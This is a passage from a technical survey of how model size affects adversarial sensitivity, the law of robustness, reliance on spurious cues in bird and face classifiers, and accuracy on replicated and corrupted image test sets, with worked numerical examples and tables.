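|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.07 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1.02 | 43 |
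| 4 | 4,000 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Augmentation lowers the feature-to-sample ratio γ. This helps an under-parameterised denoiser, whose γ is already below 1, but moves an over-parameterised one towards the error peak. Here, the over-parameterised denoiser needs ten copies of the data to get a lower error than with one. Kausik and colleagues confirmed the pattern by repeating 1,000 CIFAR images, and also tested mixtures of CIFAR and STL10.

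### Noise chosen to do harm

Random noise mostly misses the directions to which a model is sensitive. If a linear model has d inputs and weights w, a random perturbation of length α changes its prediction by a squared amount that averages α²‖w‖²/d. An adversary who knows the weights can point a perturbation of the same length along w, which makes the squared change α²‖w‖². For an image of 3,072 numbers, that is 3,072 times the average squared change from random noise.

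Low error on ordinary inputs does not protect against this. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study minimum-norm regression under Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting. As n grows, the ordinary excess error goes to zero, but the error under chosen perturbations of any fixed length grows without limit, even though the true rule has bounded weights. The cause is the label noise stored in the weak directions. Its contribution to ‖w‖² is of order

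nσ²/(sum of the weak variances)

Benign overfitting requires the total variance to be small compared with n, which makes this ratio large.

The earlier example with 100 samples, five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones illustrates the conflict.

| Variance of each weak direction | Ordinary excess error | Stored noise in ‖w‖² | Error added by a perturbation of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.06 | 1,000 | 10 |
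| 0.001 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The last column includes only the stored noise. The true weights would add at most 0.05. The most accurate model is by far the most sensitive. It has large weights in the weak directions, where inputs hardly vary, so those weights have little effect until someone perturbs the input along those directions. Without label noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm cannot exceed theirs.

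Hao and Zhang also prove that, under further conditions, no ridge penalty gives both low sensitivity and an ordinary error that falls as fast as it does without a penalty. These conditions require the variances and the true weights to decay slowly, and this example does not meet them. In the first row, a ridge penalty of 10 would cut the stored noise from about 1,000 to 0.1 and raise the ordinary error only from 0.06 to about 0.08.

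The amount of label noise also matters. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that linear classifiers trained on deliberately perturbed examples, a method called adversarial training, can overfit noisy labels and remain nearly optimal under moderate perturbations. Hao and Zhang consider this compatible with their own result because it applies when the noise is low.

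Other ways of fitting noisy labels exactly have the same problem. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a lower bound on the adversarial error of every such method, including those whose ordinary error converges at the best possible rate. If a training point is within the adversary's reach, the adversary can move the test input onto it and make the model return that point's noisy label.

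More data makes this easier, because a test point is more likely to have a training point nearby. With inputs spread evenly over a unit square and perturbations of length up to 0.01, a typical test point has a training point within that distance 27% of the time with 1,000 samples and 96% of the time with 10,000. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The harm disappears if the model may miss the labels by more than the typical label error. But their bound explains little about images, because in thousands of dimensions a small region around a test input would almost never contain a training point.

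### The law of robustness

These results seem to conflict with a theorem that large models are necessary for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in a model's output per unit change in its input. For a linear model, it is the length of w. They show that n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels, but fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about nd. Apart from constants and logarithms, a model with p parameters that fits them has a Lipschitz constant of at least

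√(nd/p)

Their argument is a count of functions:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and give each input a random label of +1 or −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it can rarely be near both +1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n samples have that label, so the function fits all of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
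3. A model with p parameters of limited size contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions.
4. Some function in the model is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, nd is 153.6 million. With inputs scaled to length 1 and labels between −1 and 1, the bound without its constants is:

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
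|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1,649,402 (the size of small Inception) | 9.7 |
| 15.4 million | 3.2 |
| 153.6 million | 1 |

At a Lipschitz constant of 55, moving an input by 0.018 can be enough to change a prediction from 1 to 0.

The theorem requires noisy labels, parameters that grow no faster than a power of n and d, and a training error clearly below the noise level, so the law does not apply if training stops at that level. The theorem also requires isoperimetry, the property used in the first step of the proof. Gaussian inputs, points on a sphere and mixtures of such distributions all have this property.

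Real images may have a much lower effective dimension than their pixel count. If the effective dimension were 30 for CIFAR-10, nd would be only 1.5 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they call such estimates highly speculative.

Without isoperimetry, the bound can lose its dependence on d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a bound of order √(n/p), which is just 1 at p = n. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) connect robustness to error on perturbed test data, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Their bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary input distributions is of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10's dimensions this is about 1.004, so it is almost uninformative for images.

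The limit on parameter size is necessary in general. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that breaks the law by encoding its information in one enormous parameter, as in the earlier sine curve example. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that large weights cannot break the law this way in two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden unit bends the function along its own hyperplane, and bends on different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so large weights cannot combine into a smooth function. For n samples and width W, the bound is √(n/W) divided by the square root of a logarithm, up to an unknown constant. With 50,000 samples and 512 units, √(n/W) is 9.9, but the logarithmic factor reduces it to about 2 before the constant is applied.

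### Large enough to be smooth, but not necessarily smooth

The law is compatible with Hao and Zhang's result because it only sets a lower limit on the number of parameters. A model with far fewer than nd parameters cannot fit noisy labels smoothly. A larger model may be able to, but training can still produce a steep fit.

In linear regression, extra features do not even lower √(nd/p), because each one adds both a parameter and an input dimension. This means that p = d and √(nd/p) is always √n. With isotropic inputs of length 1 and far more features than samples, the minimum-norm fit to random labels of +1 and −1 has a weight vector of length about √n, which matches the law.

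Hao and Zhang extend their result to very wide two-layer networks that behave almost linearly during training. These networks can have far more than nd parameters, but the proof still assumes more input dimensions than samples, which rules out the full CIFAR-10 training set. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all work on benign overfitting in networks has a similar restriction.

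von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, cite a proof that over-parameterisation is enough for smoothness in some nearly linear networks but not in a random-feature model. Their own theorem extends the law to classifiers, for which the Lipschitz constant is misleading because multiplying all the scores by ten changes it without changing any decision. They instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Classifiers that fit noisy labels again need about nd parameters to keep this distance large.

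Von Berg and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose with width and then levelled off, following the same trend as test accuracy. The largest fully connected network, with eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd. The distance therefore levelled off well below the network size the law suggests for the full pixel dimension. They attribute this to the networks approaching the best classifier their architecture allows, which on CIFAR-10 was right only about half the time.

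Smoothness does not guarantee accuracy either. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters suffice for a smooth exact fit. Their model stores every training input with its label and places a smooth bump of the right height at each input. If the inputs are well separated, the model's Lipschitz constant stays bounded however many samples there are, but the model predicts zero far from the training inputs.

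## Bird and face classifiers that rely on misleading cues

A classifier that relies on a spurious feature, such as the background, can misclassify even an image free of noise. In the theory of covariate shift, extra random features usually lowered the error, but the theory did not settle how model size affects the worst error among several groups. Experiments on images of birds and faces suggest that this effect depends on the training method.

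### Two data sets with four groups each

Waterbirds is a data set for testing whether a classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, oceans and lakes. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025), only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

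CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to identify whether the person has blond hair. The misleading cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men.

| Waterbirds | Share of training data | CelebA | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 73% | women, not blond | 44% |
| waterbirds on water | 22% | men, not blond | 41% |
| landbirds on water | 4% | women, blond | 14% |
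| waterbirds on land | 1% | men, blond | 1% |

Researchers usually weight the groups by these shares when they calculate the average error. On Waterbirds, a classifier that used only the background would therefore have an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%.

### Larger models and reweighted groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land have little influence on it. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) divided each image's loss by its group's share of the training data. A waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. This reweighting requires someone to record the group of every training image.

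A ten-layer ResNet of width 1, trained on CelebA, misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. Wider networks, up to width 96, classified every training image correctly, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%.

For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and fed the result into a random-feature classifier with up to 10,000 features. The worst-group test error was lowest (26.6%) with 90 features, which were too few to fit the training data. Among models with zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. On both data sets, the average error fell as the models grew.

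The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, although they fitted every training example in these groups. They had memorised those examples through patterns that do not carry over to new images. A large model could instead have used the same patterns as the small one and memorised only the images the small one gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues explain why training doesn't produce that solution.

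### What it costs to memorise an exception

When a linear classifier can fit every training example, long training without a penalty leads to the classifier that separates the classes by the required margin with the smallest sum of squared weights. Reweighting the groups does not change this classifier, because every example has to clear the margin however much it counts.

To see which features this solution uses, suppose there are 1,000 training images, each labelled +1 or −1. One feature describes the background and agrees with the label in 950 images. Another describes the bird and agrees in 800, because the same fraction of birds in every group is hard to recognise. Each image also has its own noise pattern, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, which a large model can use to memorise that image. The classifier must give a score of at least 1 to each image labelled +1 and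 at most −1 to each image labelled −1.

A weight of 1 on a feature gives the required score on images where the feature agrees with the label and a score of −1 on the rest. To correct one of these exceptions, the model has to add 2 to the score through that image's noise pattern, which adds 2² = 4 to the sum of squared weights.

| Feature used | Images to memorise | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
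| Background | 50 | 1 + 50 × 4 = 201 |
| Bird | 200 | 1 + 200 × 4 = 801 |

The fit with the smallest weight norm uses both features, with a weight of about 0.81 on the background and 0.16 on the bird. A new image has a new noise pattern, which adds nothing to the score, so the background determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree. The classifier therefore gets every new image with a matching background right and all others wrong, which gives an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%.

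A smaller model without the noise features cannot memorise anything. Reweighting then gives matching and mismatched backgrounds equal influence, so the background carries no information and the model uses only the bird. Its error is 20% in every group. The large model's average error is a quarter of that, but its worst-group error is five times as high.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this comparison for Gaussian features. If the cue is precise enough, a classifier that uses it can fit the data with a sum of squared weights that grows only with the number of exceptions. For any classifier that ignores the cue, the sum grows with the whole training set, because the noisier core feature is wrong for a fixed share of all images. Under their conditions, the worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise features and can be below a quarter with none. These conditions are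 extreme, requiring at least 2,000 matching examples for every exception, compared with about 19 in Waterbirds. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it operates in image classifiers comes from the experiments. Sagawa and colleagues also mention another possible cause, that the rule for recognising the bird may be accurate but complicated, and training may favour simpler rules.

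### When size helps the worst group

If the preceding argument is right, increasing a model's size should do harm only when exceptions are rare and the cue is informative. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with 3,000 simulated examples, each with 100 core numbers and 100 cue numbers. In the basic setting, 90% of the examples matched the cue, and the core numbers had 100 times the noise variance of the cue numbers. Worst-group error was lowest, at 28.5%, in an under-parameterised model and levelled off at around 55% in very large models.

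They then changed one property at a time. When matching and mismatched examples were equally common, over-parameterised models had a lower worst-group error than every under-parameterised model. The best model was also over-parameterised when they replaced the cue with pure noise. When they varied the cue's precision, small models did better only if the cue was at least as informative as the core feature. The average error fell as model size increased in every setting.

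*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks trained without reweighting relied almost exclusively on simple cues, such as the brightness of the background. These networks tended to do better across groups when the spurious correlation was weaker.

If models favor the cue with fewer exceptions, discarding matching examples should also help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images until all four groups were the size of the smallest. In the invented example, this leaves 100 images. The background disagrees with the label in 50 of them and the bird in 20, so relying on the bird now leaves fewer exceptions. The same procedure leaves 224 images in Waterbirds and 3.4% of the training data in CelebA. Larger models then had lower average and worst-group errors.

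| Training on CelebA | Model | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | width 96 | 4.6% | above 50% |
| Reweighted | under-parameterised | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampled | over-parameterised | 11.1% | 15.1% |

A strong ridge penalty can also help, because it stops a large reweighted model from fitting every training example. The penalty lowered these models' worst-group error but raised their average error. Even with the penalty, the reweighted model with the lowest worst-group error on CelebA was under-parameterised, while larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds.

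### Larger networks without reweighting

Reweighting and subsampling require group labels, which are often unavailable. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training without these labels. They varied the depth and width of several types of network, some with random starting weights and some pretrained on other data. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The misleading cues in MultiNLI are words such as "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions.

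Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Size made little difference when models started from random weights. In pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet18.

These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues. In their reweighted experiments, the group weights helped the small models but not the large ones. Ordinary training doesn't use these weights, so larger models have no such benefit to lose. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group error of about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA at every model size. When Pham and colleagues repeated that set-up, the error on Waterbirds also remained around 50% in large models. The finding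 that larger models do no harm is therefore only weakly reassuring, because the small models already perform so poorly.

The two studies also enlarged different parts of the model. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and added random features on top of it, which adds capacity to memorise but no new information about the birds. Pham and colleagues used larger pretrained networks, which may describe birds more precisely. If so, a model that relies on the bird has fewer images left to memorise, which makes the bird easier to use.

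Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown. They found that directly minimising the worst group's loss generally does better than ordinary training when the groups are known.

### Over-parameterisation as a ridge penalty

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse ordinary training without separate groups. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue background. The label depends only on the core part, but the two parts are correlated. To measure how much the model relies on the background, they combine that background with an unrelated foreground and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original image's label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

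Linear regression with more samples than input dimensions and no penalty has zero reliance on average, because the fitted weights equal the true ones plus random error. A ridge penalty changes this. Suppose the label equals a single core feature, the cue has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both have variance 1, and there are very many samples. The fitted weights are then:

| Ridge penalty per sample | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the cue |
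|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The penalty moves weight to the cue because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight and predict almost as well. A very large penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error lies in the range where reliance on the cue is still rising. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated core features of equal variance and enough samples per input dimension. Under these conditions, tuning the penalty on in-distribution data produces a model that relies on the cue to some extent. This reliance does no harm while boats usually appear on blue backgrounds, but it raises the error when foreground and background vary independently.

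Over-parameterisation has a similar effect, because the non-linear part of random features acts like a ridge penalty, as it did under covariate shift. For models with far more features than samples and no explicit penalty, Bombari and Mondelli put the equivalent penalty per sample at

κd/n

where κ compares the strength of the activation function's non-linear part with that of its linear part. In their simulations, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation and 0.005 for a nearly linear one. The first model relied on the cue and the second hardly did. The number of features p does not appear in the formula, so once p is far above n, more features neither increase nor reduce the reliance. This fits the flat results that Pham and colleagues found for networks trained from random weights, though the theory covers only models with a fixed first layer.

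The penalty seems to have the opposite effect in the reweighted experiments, where a strong penalty helped the worst group. The group weights had already made the cue useless, and the penalty kept the model from cancelling their effect by memorising the training examples. In ordinary training the cue remains useful, so a moderate penalty increases the weight the model gives it.

### Retraining the last layer

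A classifier that relies on the background may still compute features that describe the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested it on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

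| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group error, ordinary images | Worst-group error, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 61.6% | 6.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had the useful features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

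Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced the last layer of an ordinarily trained network with one fitted to a small held-out set with groups of equal size. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error fell from 25.1% to 7.1%, while the average error rose from 1.9% to 5.8%. On CelebA, the worst-group error fell from 53.1% to 11.7%, and the average error rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. On MultiNLI, the worst-group error fell less, from 34.1% to 25.3%.

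Menon and colleagues earlier retrained the last layer on part of the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data work significantly better. This is likely because the network has already memorised the exceptions in its training data, so its features for those images are a poor guide to how it treats new ones.

Training does not always produce the needed features. Kirichenko and colleagues also placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle accurately. It could when the correlation was 99% or when the lower image was simpler, such as another digit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the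 worst group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

The method also needs a set of images with known groups. AFR, a later variant by Qiu and colleagues, does not need a balanced set because it gives more weight to held-out examples on which the network has a high loss. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists a worst-group error of 11.1% for AFR on Waterbirds, using an image network from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web.

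Because the last layer has few parameters, reweighting can work there. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the best weight for a linear classifier with squared error when one class is rarer than the other. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and r = (1 − π)/π the usual weight, which makes both classes count equally. For a feature-to-sample ratio γ below 2π, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

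r + (r − 1)γ/(2π − γ)

With π = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4, but the weight that equalises the errors is 7. This weight grows without limit as γ approaches 0.4, and beyond that no weight equalises the errors. Reweighting can therefore begin to fail well before the interpolation threshold.

Below that limit, reweighting does better than subsampling. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the formulas for this example give an error of 5.5% in both classes with a weight of 7, and 9.1% with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it discards data the model could have used, which raises the feature-to-sample ratio from 0.2 to 0.5. In the over-parameterised models of Sagawa and colleagues, subsampling did better because reweighting had no lasting effect.

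The theory addresses rare classes rather than misleading cues, and it assumes Gaussian features with equal noise in every direction. In real networks, most last-layer features are largely redundant, so Stromberg and colleagues counted only the main directions of variation, of which there were three for a hair-type task on CelebA. With 20 retraining images, the resulting weight performed much better than the usual one, though it did not exactly match the best weight.

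### Large models trained on web images

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without training on the task, by comparing each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars contains artificial images of city and country cars with two misleading cues, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow.

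The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The last row compares models that differ only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with parameter count | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
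| Average change per step up in size | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

On CelebA, larger models did better overall but not in the matched comparisons, so the overall correlation with size probably reflects other differences, such as more training data. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 of the matched comparisons and fell in 13. The changes were often very large, and in one family accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the model grew. The average loss of 4.2 points is therefore less informative than the lack of a reliable gain.

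The correlation with parameter count was 0.52 for cars whose background and second object both matched, and 0.16 for cars where neither did. The correlation with training data size was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

Sarridis and colleagues also argue that careful selection of training data improves accuracy on the worst group by up to 25 points. In their comparison, models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of about the same size averaged 54.1%. These models also differ in architecture, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. With another pair of collections, each with about a billion images, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions both averaged 62.0%.

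The memorisation argument does not apply directly to these models, because nobody trained them on the hair or car labels. Their reliance on cues comes from regularities in the web data. Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that every such model it tested on Waterbirds without task-specific training did noticeably worse when the cue was misleading, though the artificial images may cause some errors.

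Fine-tuning can reduce a model's reliance on misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two multimodal models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on mixtures of ordinary images and images with many kinds of misleading cue. As the share of misleading images rose, the models became more accurate on kinds of cue they had not seen in fine-tuning, but less accurate on images without misleading cues.

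## Image classifiers on new test sets and corrupted photographs

Researchers knew in advance which cue would mislead a classifier in the bird and face examples, but usually nobody knows how new photographs will differ from old ones. Even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of images again can produce a harder test. Larger models usually make fewer errors on new photographs than smaller ones, but the improvement is mostly what you would expect from their accuracy on familiar images.

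### Two test sets collected again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection and matched the keywords behind each class, and two of the researchers labeled the images by the original instructions. The resulting set of 2,000 images is now called CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures from the same period as the originals and showed each to at least ten paid workers, who marked the pictures that contained the named object. The main version of this set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

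Every classifier did worse on the new images, by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, however, and their accuracies lay close to straight lines:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

| Classifier | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Value on the line |
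|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 72.0 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 |
| Best network tested | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| AlexNet, 8 layers | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| VGG-19, 19 layers | ImageNet | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-152, 152 layers | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
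| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 |

Neither parameter count nor depth alone determines a network's place on the line. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters, and VGG-19 has more than twice as many. On CIFAR-10, the 28-layer network is more accurate than the 110-layer one, which is much narrower.

Because the slope (1.69) is greater than 1, the gap between accuracy on the old and new test sets shrinks as classifiers improve, from 12.5 points for random features to 2.9 for the best network. But the ratio of new error to old error grows. The random-feature model's error rises from 14.4% to 26.9%, a factor of 1.9, and the best network's rises from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8. The same pattern appears in the theory of random features under covariate shift.

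The slope is above 1 on both tests, so the later models' gains did not shrink on new images. If researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the same test images, those gains should have partly vanished and the slope should be below 1. This doesn't exclude a form of tuning that inflates every model's score equally. Chance explains only about one point of the drop in accuracy.

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder. To test this, they assembled three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same source, using different rules about how many workers had to select a picture. In the version behind the figures above, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in the version with an average of 85% and rose by 2.1 points in the version with an average of 93%. The pictures in all three versions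 are correctly labelled.

The original images averaged only 71%, so by this measure the first version should have been no harder. The measure may be misleading, because ten workers give only a rough estimate. An ambiguous picture from the unfiltered pool can get a high score by luck, so the new images may be harder than their scores suggest. They do not seem harder for people, at least on CIFAR-10, where a small test found little difference in human accuracy.

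### Further along the line or above it

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the distance from the line into a measure. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy would have:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

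Here β is the line fitted to ordinary models. This example uses the ImageNet line above as β and compares three hypothetical models. Model B is a larger version of A, and C is the same size as A but was trained on different data.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Value on the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 63.0 | 57.5 | 5.5 |

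B has the lowest error on the new images, so it is the best choice for someone who wants the most correct answers. Its accuracy falls by 11.4 points, slightly less than A's 12.5, exactly as expected from its higher original accuracy. C's accuracy falls by only 7 points, far less than expected.

People who say that larger models are more robust may mean that these models have lower out-of-distribution error, as B does compared with A. Or they may mean that larger models lose less accuracy on new data than their in-distribution accuracy predicts, which would require B to lie above the line.

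A model above the line can also be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues tested networks on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Networks trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50s, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points, because it also lowered accuracy on ordinary frames.

### Thousands of models on the same line

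Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among models without special training, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which contains objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Changing the architecture mostly shifted accuracy on the standard and new test sets together, along the same linear trend.

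*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, including classifying satellite images. It plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The trends are straighter on this scale because it removes the ceiling at 100%.

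For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, another replication, the fit had an R² of 0.997. The models stayed on the same line when Miller and colleagues varied model size, length of training and the number of training images (from 1% to 80% of the full set). Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which are not neural networks, also fell on that line.

These experiments support the first claim about larger models and count against the second. They also show why it is hard to attribute the gain to size. Larger networks usually get more computation and often more data, and all three move a model in the same direction along the same line, so we can't tell from a model's position which of them moved it there.

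### Noise, blur and fog

Corrupted photographs favour large networks more. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths. For each kind, they added up a network's errors over the five strengths and divided by AlexNet's total. A network's score is the average of these 15 ratios as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100.

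A network can score well on this measure simply because it makes fewer errors on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore compares how much corruption raises each network's error. If fog raises AlexNet's error by 30 points and another network's by 24, the second network scores 80.

| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
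| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 is far more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, but corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's. In the DenseNet and ResNeXt families, the larger network is better on all three measures. DenseNet-161 is wider as well as deeper than DenseNet-121.

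Architecture can matter more than size. DenseNet-121 has about a third as many parameters as ResNet-50 and makes more errors on clean images, but it does better on corrupted ones.

The relative score comes closer to testing the second claim, but it doesn't measure effective robustness, because it compares each network's drop in accuracy with AlexNet's and not with the drop expected from its accuracy on clean images. Success on corrupted images is also a weak predictor of success on new photographs. Among the models with special training or extra data that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

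Size also helps with changes of style. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), a ResNet-152 had an error of 6.8% on ordinary photographs of these classes and 58.7% on the renditions. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives 7.1% and 60.7% for a ResNet-101. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ten times as much labelled data had an error of 7.0% on photographs and 62.8% on renditions. Extra depth lowered the error on renditions more than extra data did, at nearly equal accuracy on photographs, which is some evidence for the second claim.

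But a network in the same comparison, pretrained on about a thousand times as much labelled data, had errors of 4.1% and 24.2%. No increase in depth brought the errors close to those levels. Larger models also did not do markedly better on DeepFashion Remixed, a test with photographs of clothing.

### Changing the data and keeping the model

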